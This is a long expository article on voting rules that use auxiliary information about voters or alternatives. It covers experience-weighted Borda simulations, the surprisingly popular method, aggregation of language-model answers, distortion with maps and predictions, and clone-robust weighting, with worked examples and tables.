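| 30 | 0.6629 | 0.6555 | 0.6069 | 0.6058 | 0.5935 | 0.5356 |
| 100 | 0.3308 | 0.3270 | 0.2890 | 0.2886 | 0.2788 | 0.2390 |
| 300 | 0.1385 | 0.1369 | 0.1177 | 0.1173 | 0.1125 | 0.0936 |

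With 100 voters, the gap between Borda and the benchmark is 0.0918. Case 4 closes 46 per cent of it and the learned rule 57 per cent. A rule that is given rankings instead of numbers should not be expected to close all of it, since part of the benchmark's advantage comes from the numbers. Plain Borda would need about 121 voters to match Case 4 and 127 to match the learned rule, based on interpolation between the results for 100 and 300 voters. Knowing everyone's experience therefore helps about as much as adding a fifth to a quarter more voters, which is a useful but modest gain.

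When there are few voters, a rule can do slightly better than the benchmark, which picks the alternative with the highest average even if that average rests on very few observations. A better rule would discount such averages by taking into account the range of plausible qualities. With three voters, the learned rule comes within 0.005 of the benchmark, probably in part because it learned from its training examples to discount these averages somewhat.

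With 100 voters, weighted Borda closes only 4 per cent of the gap. I think this result owes a lot to how the simulation assigns experience. Each voter's ten counts are independent draws from the same range, so a voter's average count is usually between about 21 and 30. Voters therefore differ greatly in which alternatives they know but very little in how much they know overall, and a single weight per voter can reflect only how much they know overall. On a real panel, some reviewers have read far more than others across the whole field. If each reviewer knew all the papers equally well, weighting Borda ballots by the square root of the count would be the same rule as Case 4.

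The form of the ballot matters more than the counts. When voters name only their favourite, the results with correct counts are as follows.

| Rule | 3 voters | 100 voters | 300 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1.3509 | 0.6905 | 0.3807 |
| Weighted plurality | 1.3232 | 0.6721 | 0.3680 |
| Case 5, lower bound | 1.2903 | 0.6224 | 0.3302 |
| Case 5, zero | 1.2847 | 0.6074 | 0.3193 |
| Case 5, Monte Carlo | 1.2848 | 0.6066 | 0.3178 |

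Plurality with 300 voters does worse than plain Borda with 100. Adding experience counts to the top-choice ballots roughly makes up the difference, so 300 voters who give their top choice and their experience do about as well as 100 who give only a full ranking. An organiser who can ask voters for one thing beyond their top choice should therefore ask for the rest of the ranking rather than their experience.

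Pitis and Zhang repeated the test with clearer observations, reducing the variance from 1,000 to 10, and the order of the rules changed. The voter with 25 observations of each alternative now ranks two alternatives one unit apart correctly 87 per cent of the time.

| Rule | 3 voters | 10 voters | 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.1754 | 0.0631 | 0.0068 |
| Weighted Borda | 0.1688 | 0.0590 | 0.0062 |
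| Case 4 | 0.1711 | 0.0603 | 0.0064 |
| Case 4, normalised | 0.1479 | 0.0487 | 0.0050 |
| Learned rule | 0.1767 | 0.0605 | 0.0065 |
| Benchmark | 0.1075 | 0.0312 | 0.0030 |

The normalised rule leads at every group size. Without the repair, Case 4 falls behind weighted Borda, as Pitis and Zhang expected, because clear observations make the failure with unequal counts more common. When votes are mostly right, an alternative that ranks first probably deserves to, even if it was badly observed, so a rule that marks it down for lack of observations discards good evidence.

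The learned rule loses its advantage and, with three voters, does slightly worse than Borda. Its training examples all had the higher variance, so it had learned only how to treat very noisy votes. A designer would therefore need a fair idea of how noisy the votes are before training such a rule. When the noise is unknown, the normalised formula is the safer choice, since it performs nearly as well as the best derived rule in the noisy test and is clearly the best in the less noisy one.

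The gain from using the counts is also very small in absolute terms when votes are clear and plentiful. With 100 voters, the normalised rule improves on Borda by 0.0018, less than a five-hundredth of the typical spread in quality among the alternatives. In the noisy test, Case 4's advantage over Borda is largest with 30 voters, at 0.056. Smaller groups have too little evidence for any rule to do well, and larger groups begin to find good alternatives even without the counts.

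### When the counts are wrong

Real records of experience would contain mistakes, so Pitis and Zhang ran the noisy test again with two kinds of error in the counts. In one version, they changed every count by a random percentage between −50 and +50. In the other, they replaced a third of the counts with random numbers between 1 and 50. These are the results for 100 voters:

| Rule | Correct counts | Counts up to 50% off | A third replaced |
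|---|---|---|---|
| Borda | 0.3308 | 0.3308 | 0.3308 |
| Weighted Borda | 0.3270 | 0.3281 | 0.3298 |
| Case 4 | 0.2890 | 0.2918 | 0.3079 |
| Case 4, normalised | 0.2886 | 0.2912 | 0.3080 |
| Learned rule | 0.2788 | 0.2964 | 0.3131 |
| Benchmark | 0.2390 | 0.2539 | 0.3492 |
| Plurality | 0.6905 | 0.6905 | 0.6905 |
| Case 5, zero | 0.6074 | 0.6160 | 0.6524 |
| Case 5, Monte Carlo | 0.6066 | 0.6167 | 0.6592 |
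| Case 5, lower bound | 0.6224 | 0.6260 | 0.7405 |

Percentage errors do little harm. Case 4 keeps 93 per cent of its advantage over Borda, partly because its weights depend on square roots, so halving all of a voter's counts lowers her weight by only 29 per cent. These errors harm the learned rule more, but a second network, trained on counts with this kind of error, reached 0.2861, the best result for any rule that uses only rankings.

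Replaced counts are more damaging, since a voter who has made one observation can be recorded as having made fifty. Case 4 still beats Borda and keeps 55 per cent of its advantage. The benchmark becomes worse than plain Borda, which ignores the counts, because it multiplies each average by its recorded count and so can give the most weight to the most erratic average in the election. Rankings limit the damage, because an average that is far too high can at most put an alternative at the top of one ballot. If the organisers doubt their records of experience, they may do better to ask for rankings even when voters could supply numbers.

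The lower-bound rule fails this test. Its regret of 0.7405 is higher than plurality's, and it does worse than plurality at every group size from ten voters upwards. Pitis and Zhang write that the earlier trend, in which both Case 4 and Case 5 rules beat their baselines, continues when a third of the counts are replaced. Their results contradict this for the lower-bound rule, although the other two Case 5 rules still beat plurality.

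The paper doesn't explain the failure. Part of the cause is probably that an alternative a voter has barely observed has an erratic average, so it is unusually likely to be her favourite by luck. A correct count lets the rule identify such a vote, but a replacement count averages about 25, so it tends to hide how little she has observed. This problem affects every rule that uses counts, so it doesn't explain why the lower bound suffers so much more than the other two approximations. The zero version is the best choice when a rule must work with top choices and unreliable records, and it is also the simplest to calculate.

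### What the simulations leave out

All these votes were simulated and, apart from the errors in the counts, followed the noise model that Pitis and Zhang used to derive their rules. The tests show that the approximations work when the model is true, but not whether people's opinions behave like averages of normally distributed observations, or whether a person's hundredth encounter with something teaches her as much as her first.

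The model also treats two reviewers who have checked the same claims the same number of times as equally accurate, even if one is careful and the other careless. A count of experience can therefore mislead where a record of marked answers would not. Experience is hard to count, too. A reviewer who reads one paper twice hasn't made two independent observations of it, and it is unclear how many observations a year in the field amounts to.

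Pitis and Zhang acknowledge that they assume independent voters and cover one noise model and one kind of auxiliary information. They suggest extending the work to voters who share observations, noise that depends on circumstances, and information about how similar voters are. A non-exhaustive search found no later work that extends their rules or tests them on human votes.

In the nearest test with real votes, the sign of a voter's reliability comes from the ballot itself. *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (Allouche, Lang and Yger, 2021) studies people who label images and may approve several possible answers. It assumes that a voter who approves fewer answers is more likely to know the right one, and derives rules that give smaller ballots more weight. On three sets of image labels, these rules did better than standard approval voting. This supports the general idea of weighting votes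 by a sign of reliability, but the sign used here was part of the vote, not a record of the voter's experience.

Anil and Bao (2021), in *Learning to Elect*, also studied learned voting rules, but trained several kinds of network, including Deep Sets, on rankings alone. Their aim was subjective, to choose the alternative with the highest total utility for the voters. In one simulated setting, Deep Sets chose that alternative 67 per cent of the time, against 56 per cent for Borda. Networks trained on simulated elections to imitate Borda or one of four other standard rules also worked on real rankings of sushi, films and puzzles, agreeing with the rule they imitated at least 96 per cent of the time. This is more encouraging than the learned rule's poor result with clear observations, but a network that imitates Borda has to reproduce a fixed calculation, while the right weight for experience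 depends on how noisy the observations are.

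## Can a rule find the right answer when most voters are wrong?

The capital of Pennsylvania is Harrisburg, but most people say it is Philadelphia. Asking more people doesn't help, because when voters are right less than half the time, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong. Experience is a poor guide too, since someone can visit Philadelphia often without learning where the state legislature sits. A record of past answers would help only if the people who know about Harrisburg had also done better on earlier questions.

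*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) describes a rule that gets its auxiliary information from the voters themselves. Each voter answers a yes-or-no question and predicts what percentage of the others will say yes. The rule picks the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than the voters predicted on average. If 65 per cent say yes and the average prediction is 75 per cent, "no" has 35 per cent of the votes against a predicted 25 per cent, so "no" wins even though most voters said yes.

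### Why the surprise points to the truth

Suppose there are two possible worlds. In one, Philadelphia is the capital and 86 per cent of people say it is. In the other, which is the real one, it is not the capital, but 65 per cent still say it is. The voters know both percentages but not which world they live in, and they consider the two equally likely before consulting their own memories.

A voter whose memory suggests yes then has odds of 86 to 65 that Philadelphia is the capital, or a probability of 57 per cent. She predicts that 0.57 × 86 + 0.43 × 65, or 77 per cent, will vote yes. A voter whose memory suggests no has odds of 14 to 35, or a probability of 29 per cent, and predicts 71 per cent. The average prediction over all voters is 75 per cent. Every prediction is a weighted average of 65 and 86, so it must be higher than the actual yes vote of 65 per cent.

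The general argument is just as brief. Let a be the share of votes that the correct answer receives, and b the share it would receive if it were false. A voter who gives the correct answer a probability of q predicts

qa + (1 − q)b.

If a is greater than b, this is less than a unless q = 1, so the average prediction is too low as long as some voters have doubts. The correct answer can lack a majority as long as it is more popular in the world where it is true than in the world where it is false. Here, "no" gets 35 per cent in the first and 14 per cent in the second. Prelec and colleagues prove that this condition holds whenever people vote for an answer because their evidence for it passes a fixed threshold.

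The proof assumes a very large number of honest voters who judge independently, share the same starting beliefs and know how the votes would divide in each world. Few people reason like this, but the rule can still work when voters depart from these assumptions in some ways. If each voter assumed her own answer was right, yes voters would predict 86 and no voters 65, for an average of 79, and "no" would still win. Voters who find the prediction too hard and write 50 push the result towards the majority. If half of all voters did so, the average would fall to 62.5 and "yes" would win.

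Confidence ratings cannot replace the predictions. Prelec and colleagues show this with two questions on which ideal voters give the same votes with the same confidence, even though the correct answers differ.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
|---|---|---|
| Share voting yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
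| Average predicted share of yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

A rule that uses only votes and confidence must treat both questions alike, so it gets one of them wrong. The predictions differ because people expect nearly everyone to mistakenly name Philadelphia but few to name Columbia.

### Rare knowledge and rare mistakes

The method relies on voters knowing roughly what other people believe. Suppose a hoax article claims that Pennsylvania has moved its capital to Pittsburgh, and 10 per cent of voters believe it. They realise that few people have read the article and predict that 15 per cent will agree with them. The other 90 per cent have never heard of it and predict that 3 per cent will say the capital has moved. The hoax wins because its actual share of 10 per cent exceeds the average prediction of about 4 per cent. The proof assumes ideal voters who know how often such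 hoaxes circulate, but real voters may not, and the method may then be unable to tell a rare mistake from rare knowledge.

With three or more answers, several can beat their predictions at once, so Prelec and colleagues use a different score. Let v(k) be the share of votes for answer k, and p(i|k) the share that k's voters predict for answer i. The *prediction-normalised vote* is

V(k) = v(k) × Σᵢ p(i|k)/p(k|i).

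In the example with 65 per cent voting yes, "no" scores 1.43 and "yes" 0.86. These scores are in the same ratio as the probabilities that "no" voters and "yes" voters give to the truth, 71 and 43 per cent. In effect, the formula identifies the group that would be least surprised to learn the right answer, without using that answer as an input.

The rule can fail even with ideal voters. Suppose A is correct. A's voters give it a probability of 40 per cent, B's voters give A 45 per cent and B 55 per cent, and C's voters give A 20 per cent. B's voters give the correct answer the highest probability, so the rule elects B. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that each answer's voters give it a higher probability than other voters do.

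### The experiments of 2017

Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items.

| Subject | Respondents | Items |
|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 51 business students at MIT, 32 students at Princeton and 33 members of MIT, in separate studies | 50 in each study |
| General knowledge | 39 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks | 80 |
| Skin lesions, benign or malignant | 25 dermatologists | 80 |
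| Artworks, above or below $30,000 | 20 MIT graduate students and 20 art professionals, in separate studies | 90 in each study |

The surprisingly popular rule made 21.3 per cent fewer errors than majority vote across all items. On the items with confidence ratings, it made 35.8 per cent fewer errors than majority vote and 24.2 per cent fewer than a vote weighted by confidence. It also made 22.2 per cent fewer errors than a rule that picks the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant. Prelec and colleagues report 290 items with confidence ratings, but the three studies they list as collecting ratings contain only 210.

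The gain was greatest on state capitals, where errors fell by 48 per cent. The method suited those questions because each named the state's largest city, which encouraged the Philadelphia mistake. On general knowledge, errors fell by only 14 per cent. The average prediction was between 40 and 60 per cent for 81 per cent of those items, so there was little basis for departing from the majority.

In the art studies, the majority errs for a different reason. Expensive works are rare, so voters who are unsure of a price sensibly guess low, and a majority vote counts this shared background knowledge once for every voter. An average professional had a 30 per cent chance of recognising a $100,000 work as expensive, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10 per cent of the time. Because everyone expected low guesses, the surprisingly popular rule classified a work as expensive once about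 a quarter of the panel did.

### Forecasts

The results are weaker when nobody can know the answer yet. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) compared the methods on sports and elections.

| Events | Forecasters | Majority | Confidence-weighted | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | Students | 53.9% | 55.6% | 51.4% |
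| The same games | Top fifth of the students on a football quiz | 59.0% | 59.7% | 60.2% |
| 110 American election races | Mechanical Turk workers | 79.1% | 79.6% | 80.0% |
| The same races | Top scorers on a politics quiz | 79.6% | 80.0% | 82.7% |
| 465 basketball games | Mostly members of online basketball and betting forums | 65.9% | 65.5% | 67.3% |

Among the students as a whole, the method did worse than majority vote. It came first of the three methods in all three tests with knowledgeable forecasters, but it beat majority vote by two and a half football games, three and a half races and six and a half basketball games, with ties counting as half. The website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts did better than all three methods in every test. There may be little hidden knowledge for the predictions to reveal, because no informed minority already knows who will win next Sunday's game in the way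 that one knows the capital of Pennsylvania.

### From answers to rankings

A ranking is also an answer, so in principle the prediction-normalised vote could choose among rankings. But each voter would have to predict what share of the others would submit each possible ranking. That takes 24 percentages for four alternatives and 120 for five. Hosseini, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!*, looked for easier questions. Their voters either named a top choice or ranked all the alternatives. With each kind of vote, they asked for one of three things:

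- no prediction;
- the alternative that most others would put first;
- a ranking, which meant the order of the alternatives by popularity if the voter had named only a top choice, and the most common full ranking if she had ranked them all.

Their rule applies the prediction-normalised vote to each pair of alternatives. A predicted order doesn't show how large a majority the voter expects, so the rule converts it into a percentage using two numbers fitted to earlier data. The alternative that wins the most pairs is ranked first.

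The experiment had 720 participants from Mechanical Turk and sixty questions, each about the populations of four countries, the earnings of four films or the auction prices of four paintings. Each question received twenty responses in each of the six formats. On average, participants' votes and their predictions of one another's votes were both about as inaccurate as random rankings. Combining the votes with the predictions nevertheless gave significantly better results than using either alone.

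When participants ranked the alternatives and predicted a ranking, the rule beat Borda, Copeland, plurality and the other standard rules that Hosseini and colleagues tried. It did so with a third as many votes, because the standard rules could use the ballots from all three ranking formats. Asking for a top choice and a predicted ranking also worked significantly better than asking for a full ranking and a predicted top choice. An organiser who can ask only one detailed question should therefore ask about other people's opinions, at least when most voters are poorly informed.

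The reported errors may be slightly too low, because Hosseini and colleagues fitted the two numbers on fifteen of the questions but seem to have averaged the errors over all sixty, including those fifteen.

### Ranking a few alternatives at a time

It is hard to rank 36 films, so Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences*, showed 432 participants only five alternatives at a time, out of 36 in each of the same three subjects. The sets overlapped, so the results could be joined into one long ranking. They tried applying the surprisingly popular rule to each set before combining the rankings, and also combining the votes before applying the rule. The first method worked better, and it beat the standard rules.

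When voters picked only their top two of the five alternatives and predicted the two that others would pick, the results were not significantly different from those when they ranked all five and predicted others' rankings. However, the organisers built every set from alternatives exactly six places apart in the true ranking. In a real vote nobody knows that ranking, and a set might contain five films with almost the same earnings.

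The same paper models the participants as two groups, experts and non-experts. Both groups' votes follow the Mallows model around the true ranking, but experts make fewer errors. When fitted to the data, the model estimates that fewer than 20 per cent of participants are experts. The experts' votes are close to the truth, but their predictions are further from it, as expected of people who know that most others are mistaken. Hosseini, Mandal and Puhan (2024), in *Surprisingly Popular Voting for Concentric Rank-Order Models*, found that adding a large intermediate group fits the data better. They also tried the Plackett–Luce model, in which a voter fills her ranking from the top and is more likely to choose stronger alternatives at each step.

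For both models, they derived conditions under which the surprisingly popular rule recovers the true ranking given enough votes. Under the Mallows version with two groups, for instance, the guarantee requires more experts when the non-experts are noisier. In simulations where 1 per cent of voters were experts, the rule needed fewer votes than Copeland's rule to get close to the true ranking.

These models leave out the Philadelphia problem, though. In them, every group's votes centre on the true ranking, so as long as the non-experts are even slightly better than chance, Copeland's rule would also find that ranking, but it would need more votes. The models can explain why predictions reduce the number of votes needed, but not how predictions can recover the truth when most voters share a false belief.

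### Predictions without asking anyone

Language models can answer thousands of questions, so a researcher can calculate how well one model's answers predict another's instead of asking the models to predict each other's answers. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) calls this predictive relationship "second-order information". First-order information is each model's accuracy.

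If the accuracies are known, the best weight for a model with accuracy x on questions with K options is

w = ln((K − 1)x/(1 − x)),

assuming that the models err independently and that the options appear in random order. With two options, this is the log-odds weight. With four, a model that is right half the time gets a weight of 1.10 instead of zero, because random guessing would be right only a quarter of the time.

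Ai and colleagues estimate the models' accuracies without an answer key, using how often the models agree. A hypothetical case with two options shows why this is possible. Three models have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. If their errors are independent, the best model agrees with the other two 66 and 58 per cent of the time, and those two agree with each other 54 per cent of the time. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Then 0.32 × 0.16/0.08 = 0.64, whose square root is 0.8. This equals 2x − 1, where x is the best model's accuracy, so x is 0.9.

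They also tried the surprisingly popular rule and proved that, in their setting, it gives the correct answer a smaller average lead than majority vote does. For example, two of four models might always be right while the other two guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied. Each accurate model's answer perfectly predicts the other's, so their agreement is unsurprising and the rule picks the guessers' answer. Ai and colleagues therefore reversed the comparison in a method called *Inverse Surprising Popularity*, which compares the votes with the predictions that would have followed if the other models had answered differently. Agreement between models that usually agree now counts in their favour, so the accurate pair wins.

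The experiments used groups of four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama 3.1-8B and Phi-4). The models chose the better of two responses in UltraFeedback, answered multiple-choice questions with four options in MMLU, and used data from the non-profit ARMMAN to predict which mothers would drop out of a telephone health programme.

| Questions | Majority | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Weights from estimated accuracy | Best single model |
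|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 72.21% | 73.26% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
| MMLU | 89.32% | 90.01% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| ARMMAN | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

The estimated weights beat majority vote by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points. Weights based on agreement beat majority vote in 47 of 48 combinations of models and questions, by as much as 14 points in groups with weaker models. On MMLU, using the best model alone would have been better, but identifying that model requires an answer key.

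The closest test to the Philadelphia problem uses 13,886 MMLU questions on which at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option. Majority vote was right on 17.2 per cent of them, Inverse Surprising Popularity on 18.7 and the estimated weights on 24.8. Using the weights therefore corrects some of the majority's errors, but still gives the wrong answer on most of these questions.

The calculation treats agreement as a sign of accuracy, which can mislead if models have learned the same errors. If we replace the three invented models with one of accuracy 0.9 and two identical copies of a model with accuracy 0.6, the same calculation estimates the copies' accuracy at 1 and the best model's at 0.58. Real models are less alike than that, and when Ai and colleagues used eight models, two from each of four families, their methods still beat majority vote by 0.4 to 2.2 points.

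### What the extra question costs

A prediction takes a voter little time. In the general knowledge study of Prelec and colleagues, respondents took an average of 17 seconds to answer a question, rate their confidence and predict the others' answers. Participants in the 2021 ranking experiment spent longer when the prediction was more detailed, but they rated all six formats as about equally difficult. Accuracy weights may require dozens of marked answers from each voter, and experience counts require someone to record what every voter has observed. Those records take work before the vote, but voters then have nothing extra to do, and the same records can be used for many decisions, whereas voters must make new predictions for each one.

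In return, the method works for a question asked only once. The rule satisfies anonymity, so ballots can stay unsigned, yet it can choose an informed minority's answer. A prize panel could use it without deciding in advance who the experts are. The walking club should not use it, since the rule would send everyone to the city merely because more members wanted to go there than the others had expected.

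The extra question is also unnecessary when most voters already know the answer. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* proposes weighting forecasters by their predictions of other people's answers. According to the paper, this method should improve little or not at all on a simple average when questions are easy, and should help most when they are harder.

Predictions also give voters a new way to cheat. Someone who wants "yes" to win can predict that nobody will say yes, which lowers the average prediction that "yes" has to beat. In the Philadelphia example, if 15 per cent of the electorate, all yes voters, did this, the average prediction would drop from 75 to 63 per cent and "yes" would win. Prelec and colleagues suggest a payment scheme called the *Bayesian truth serum*, which rewards accurate predictions and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted.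 The organisers can calculate the payments from the ballots, without knowing the right answer. But the payment has to be worth more to a voter than getting her way. That is easier to arrange for a quiz about state capitals than for a prize that her own student might win.

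## What does information about the alternatives add?

Past answers, experience counts and predictions of other people's votes all describe the voters, but organisers may also have information about the options. A walking club can look up how far apart two meeting points are, or see that two of the holidays on offer are in the same city. Most research on the value of such information concerns subjective social choice, so in this section the best alternative means the one with the highest total welfare, not the highest true quality.

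### How much welfare rankings can hide

*Distortion* measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it sees only rankings. Consider every set of welfare numbers that could have produced the ballots, and for each set calculate

total welfare of the best alternative ÷ total welfare of the winner.

The largest ratio is the distortion of that choice, and the largest distortion over all profiles is the distortion of the rule. A perfect rule would have a distortion of 1.

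The totals need a common scale, so the usual convention gives each voter one point to divide among the alternatives.

Suppose that plurality elects A in the sixty-voter profile, and that each voter in a group divides her point as follows.

| Voters | Ranking | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | A>B>C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 17 | B>C>A | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | B>A>C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | C>A>B | 0 | 0 | 1 |
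| 8 | C>B>A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 7.7 | 18.2 | 34.2 |

These numbers fit the ballots if we allow ties, and they make C worth about 4.5 times as much as A. No other division of the points is worse for A, so the distortion of choosing A is about 4.5. The same calculation gives 5.4 for B and 6.1 for C. By this standard A, the plurality winner, is the safest choice, even though 25 voters ranked it last. A voter must give her favourite at least a third of her point and may give the others nothing, so only first places guarantee an alternative any welfare.

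The same reasoning limits the distortion of plurality in general. With n voters and m alternatives, the winner has at least n/m first-place votes, each worth at least 1/m, so its total is at least n/m². No alternative can have a total above n, so the distortion is at most m². Ghasemi, Seddighin and Seddighin (2026) report in *Distortion in Online Voting* that the distortion of any deterministic rule (one that doesn't use chance) grows at least in proportion to m².

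Suppose there are ten alternatives. Nine of them are each the favourite of ten voters, and all ninety voters rank the tenth, X, second. If the rule elects X, the winner may be worth nothing to anyone. If it elects one of the favourites, that alternative's ten supporters may value all ten options equally, which makes the winner worth one point in total. The other eighty voters may each give half a point to X, which is then worth 41. A rule that draws lots can hedge between such cases. *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best achievable distortion then grows only in proportion to √m.

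These worst cases may be rare. *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, by Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, proves that the Borda count gives the highest welfare on average if each voter's welfare numbers are drawn at random from a uniform distribution. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, a first place among three is worth 0.75 on average, a second place 0.5 and a last place 0.25. The expected totals in the sixty-voter profile are therefore 32.25 for B, 29.5 for A and 28.25 for C. A club that votes every month has more reason to care about the average than the worst case, and so to prefer B.

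### When closer is better

Voting rules that use only rankings can guarantee much better outcomes when voters and alternatives are points in a space and every voter prefers closer alternatives. Suppose the walking club is choosing a meeting point and each member wants to travel as little as possible. Distortion is now the members' total distance to the chosen point divided by the smallest total for any available point. A kilometre is the same for every member, so the distances can be added without any further convention for comparing members.

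Suppose A and B are 2 km apart, thirty members prefer each, and the club chooses A. In the worst case, A's supporters live halfway between the two points and B's supporters live at B. The total distance is then 30 × 1 + 30 × 2 = 90 km to A and 30 km to B, a ratio of 3. Choosing B would carry the same risk, so no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. A coin toss gives an expected total of 60 km, which lowers the ratio to 2.

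The ratio cannot grow without limit here because a member who prefers A to B cannot live very close to B. The distance from A to B is at most her distance to A plus her distance to B, and her distance to A is the smaller of the two. Her distance to B is therefore at least half the distance from A to B.

Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah (2020), in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture*, proved that a rule can achieve a distortion of 3 from rankings alone, however many alternatives there are. Cai, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion*, describe a simpler rule with the same guarantee, *Plurality Veto*. Each alternative starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first. Voters then take points from the lowest alternative on their ballots that still has any. In one version, all voters do this simultaneously and at the same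 constant rate. In the sixty-voter profile, A starts with 23 points, B with 19 and C with 18. At first, 25 voters take points from A, 25 from C and ten from B, so C runs out first, then A, and B wins.

This version of the rule can elect an alternative even when every voter prefers another one. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) corrects this while keeping the distortion at 3. For randomized rules, Cai and colleagues prove that a distortion of 2.1248 is possible, and earlier work showed that no such rule can have a distortion below about 2.1126.

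A taste for mountains is not obviously a distance. Cai and colleagues answer that the rule can be used without knowing the space, since its guarantee holds in every space that fits the ballots. The guarantee still requires that such a space exists and that everyone's distances are on the same scale.

### Knowing where the alternatives are

The club does not know where its members live, but it has a map of the meeting points. Anshelevich and Zhu (2018), in *Ordinal Approximation for Social Choice, Matching, and Facility Location Problems*, propose treating each voter as if she lived at her first choice and picking the alternative with the smallest total distance. Suppose that three points lie on a straight road, A at 0 km, B at 4 km and C at 6 km, and that 23 members name A, 19 name B and 18 name C. The totals are

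- A: 19 × 4 + 18 × 6 = 184 km;
- B: 23 × 4 + 18 × 2 = 128 km;
- C: 23 × 6 + 19 × 2 = 176 km.

The rule picks B, while plurality would pick A.

This method also has a distortion of at most 3. Let W be the winner, X the best point, and T the members' total distance to X. A member can reach W by way of her first choice, F, so her distance to W is at most her distance to F plus the distance from F to W. The members' distances to their first choices add up to at most T, because each member is at least as close to F as to X. The distances from the first choices to W add up to no more than their distances to X, because the method picks the point with the smallest such sum. By the argument about A and B above, each distance from F to X is at most twice the member's own distance to X, so the distances from the first choices to X add up to at most 2T. The total distance to W is therefore at most 3T.

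When Anshelevich and Zhu published this result, the best known guarantee from rankings alone was 5. Gkatzelis and colleagues have since lowered it to 3, so the map no longer improves the guarantee for total distance, but it does shorten the ballots, since voters name only a first choice. Without a map, the distortion of plurality grows in proportion to the number of alternatives.

The map still improves the guarantee if the club cares about the *median* distance, the distance within which about half the members fall. No deterministic rule can guarantee a median distortion below 5 from rankings alone, but Anshelevich and Zhu achieve 3 with the map. Their rule needs each voter's full ranking and, for each alternative, the order of the others by distance from it, but not exact positions.

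### A prediction that may be wrong

Organisers may also have a guess about which alternative is best, perhaps from earlier votes on similar questions. A rule that uses the guess needs two guarantees. Its *consistency* is its distortion when the prediction is right, and its *robustness* is its distortion when the prediction could be anything. *Optimal Metric Distortion for Learning-Augmented Matching on the Line* (2026) cites a proof by Berger and colleagues that no deterministic voting rule can improve its consistency without making its robustness worse. For any δ from 0 up to 1, a rule with

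consistency (3 − δ)/(1 + δ)

cannot have robustness better than

(3 + δ)/(1 − δ).

At δ = 0 the rule ignores the prediction, and both figures are 3. At δ = 1/3 they are 2 and 5.

Suppose sixty members are choosing between two meeting points, A and B, which are 2 km apart. The organisers predict that A is best, and a simple threshold rule chooses A if at least twenty members vote for it. Suppose the prediction is wrong, but exactly twenty members vote for A, so A wins. If those twenty live halfway between the points and the other forty live at B, the total distance is 100 km to A and 20 km to B, a ratio of 5. Now suppose the prediction is right, but only nineteen members vote for A, so B wins. If those nineteen live at A and the other 41 live halfway, the total distance is 79 km to B and 41 km to A, a ratio of 1.9.

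The prediction has the same effect here as twenty extra ballots for A, much like prior odds in the log-odds rule. If the organisers average the two guarantees, the prediction is worth using only when its probability q of being right is greater than 2/3, because only then is 2q + 5(1 − q) less than 3.

A slightly wrong prediction raises the distortion less than a badly wrong one. Let η be the distance between the predicted point and the best one, divided by the members' average distance from the best one. At δ = 1/3, there is a rule whose distortion is at most 2 + η/2 and never exceeds 5. This improves on the guarantee of 3 when η is less than 2.

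In some problems, relying on a prediction does less harm when the prediction is wrong. *Utilitarian Distortion with Predictions* (2025) studies how to match n people with items when their welfare need not depend on distances. If a mechanism receives predicted values for each person's k top-ranked items, its distortion grows only as n/k when the prediction is right. When the prediction is wrong, the distortion grows as n², which is no faster than for the best mechanisms that use rankings alone.

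### Near-duplicates

Knowing which alternatives resemble one another helps with a weakness of the Borda count, which is that adding a near-copy of one alternative can change which of the others wins. Suppose the walking club is choosing a holiday again, and 42 members rank mountains > coast > city while 18 rank coast > city > mountains. The mountains win by 84 points to 78. The organisers then add a second hotel in the same city, and the members divide evenly over which hotel is better. All 60 members prefer the coast to either hotel, but only 42 prefer the mountains to either hotel. The extra option therefore gives the coast 60 more points and the mountains 42, and the coast now wins by 138 to 126.

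In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang seek a method that prevents near-copies from distorting the results in this way. They require that adding a near-copy barely changes the scores of the existing alternatives, and that the copy gets almost the same score as its original. They developed the method for training AI systems on human comparisons, where one answer can appear in many paraphrases, but the same weights work in a Borda count.

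The method places the alternatives in a space where similar ones are close together. The *uniqueness weight* w(y) of alternative y is the share of the space that is closer to y than to any other alternative. The weighted score is then

score of y = Σ w(z) × (number of voters who prefer y to z),

where the sum includes y itself, as a comparison that half the voters win. An alternative thus gains less from beating something that has many near-copies.

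Suppose the organisers place the holidays on a scale from 0 (remote) to 1 (urban), with the mountains at 1/6, the coast at 1/2 and the city at 5/6. Each is the closest option for one third of the scale. The second city hotel is at almost the same point as the first, so the two share the city's third.

| Alternative | Borda score before | Borda score after | Weight after | Weighted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
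| Mountains | 84 | 126 | 1/3 | 38 |
| Coast | 78 | 138 | 1/3 | 36 |
| City, first hotel | 18 | 48 | 1/6 | 16 |
| City, second hotel | – | 48 | 1/6 | 16 |

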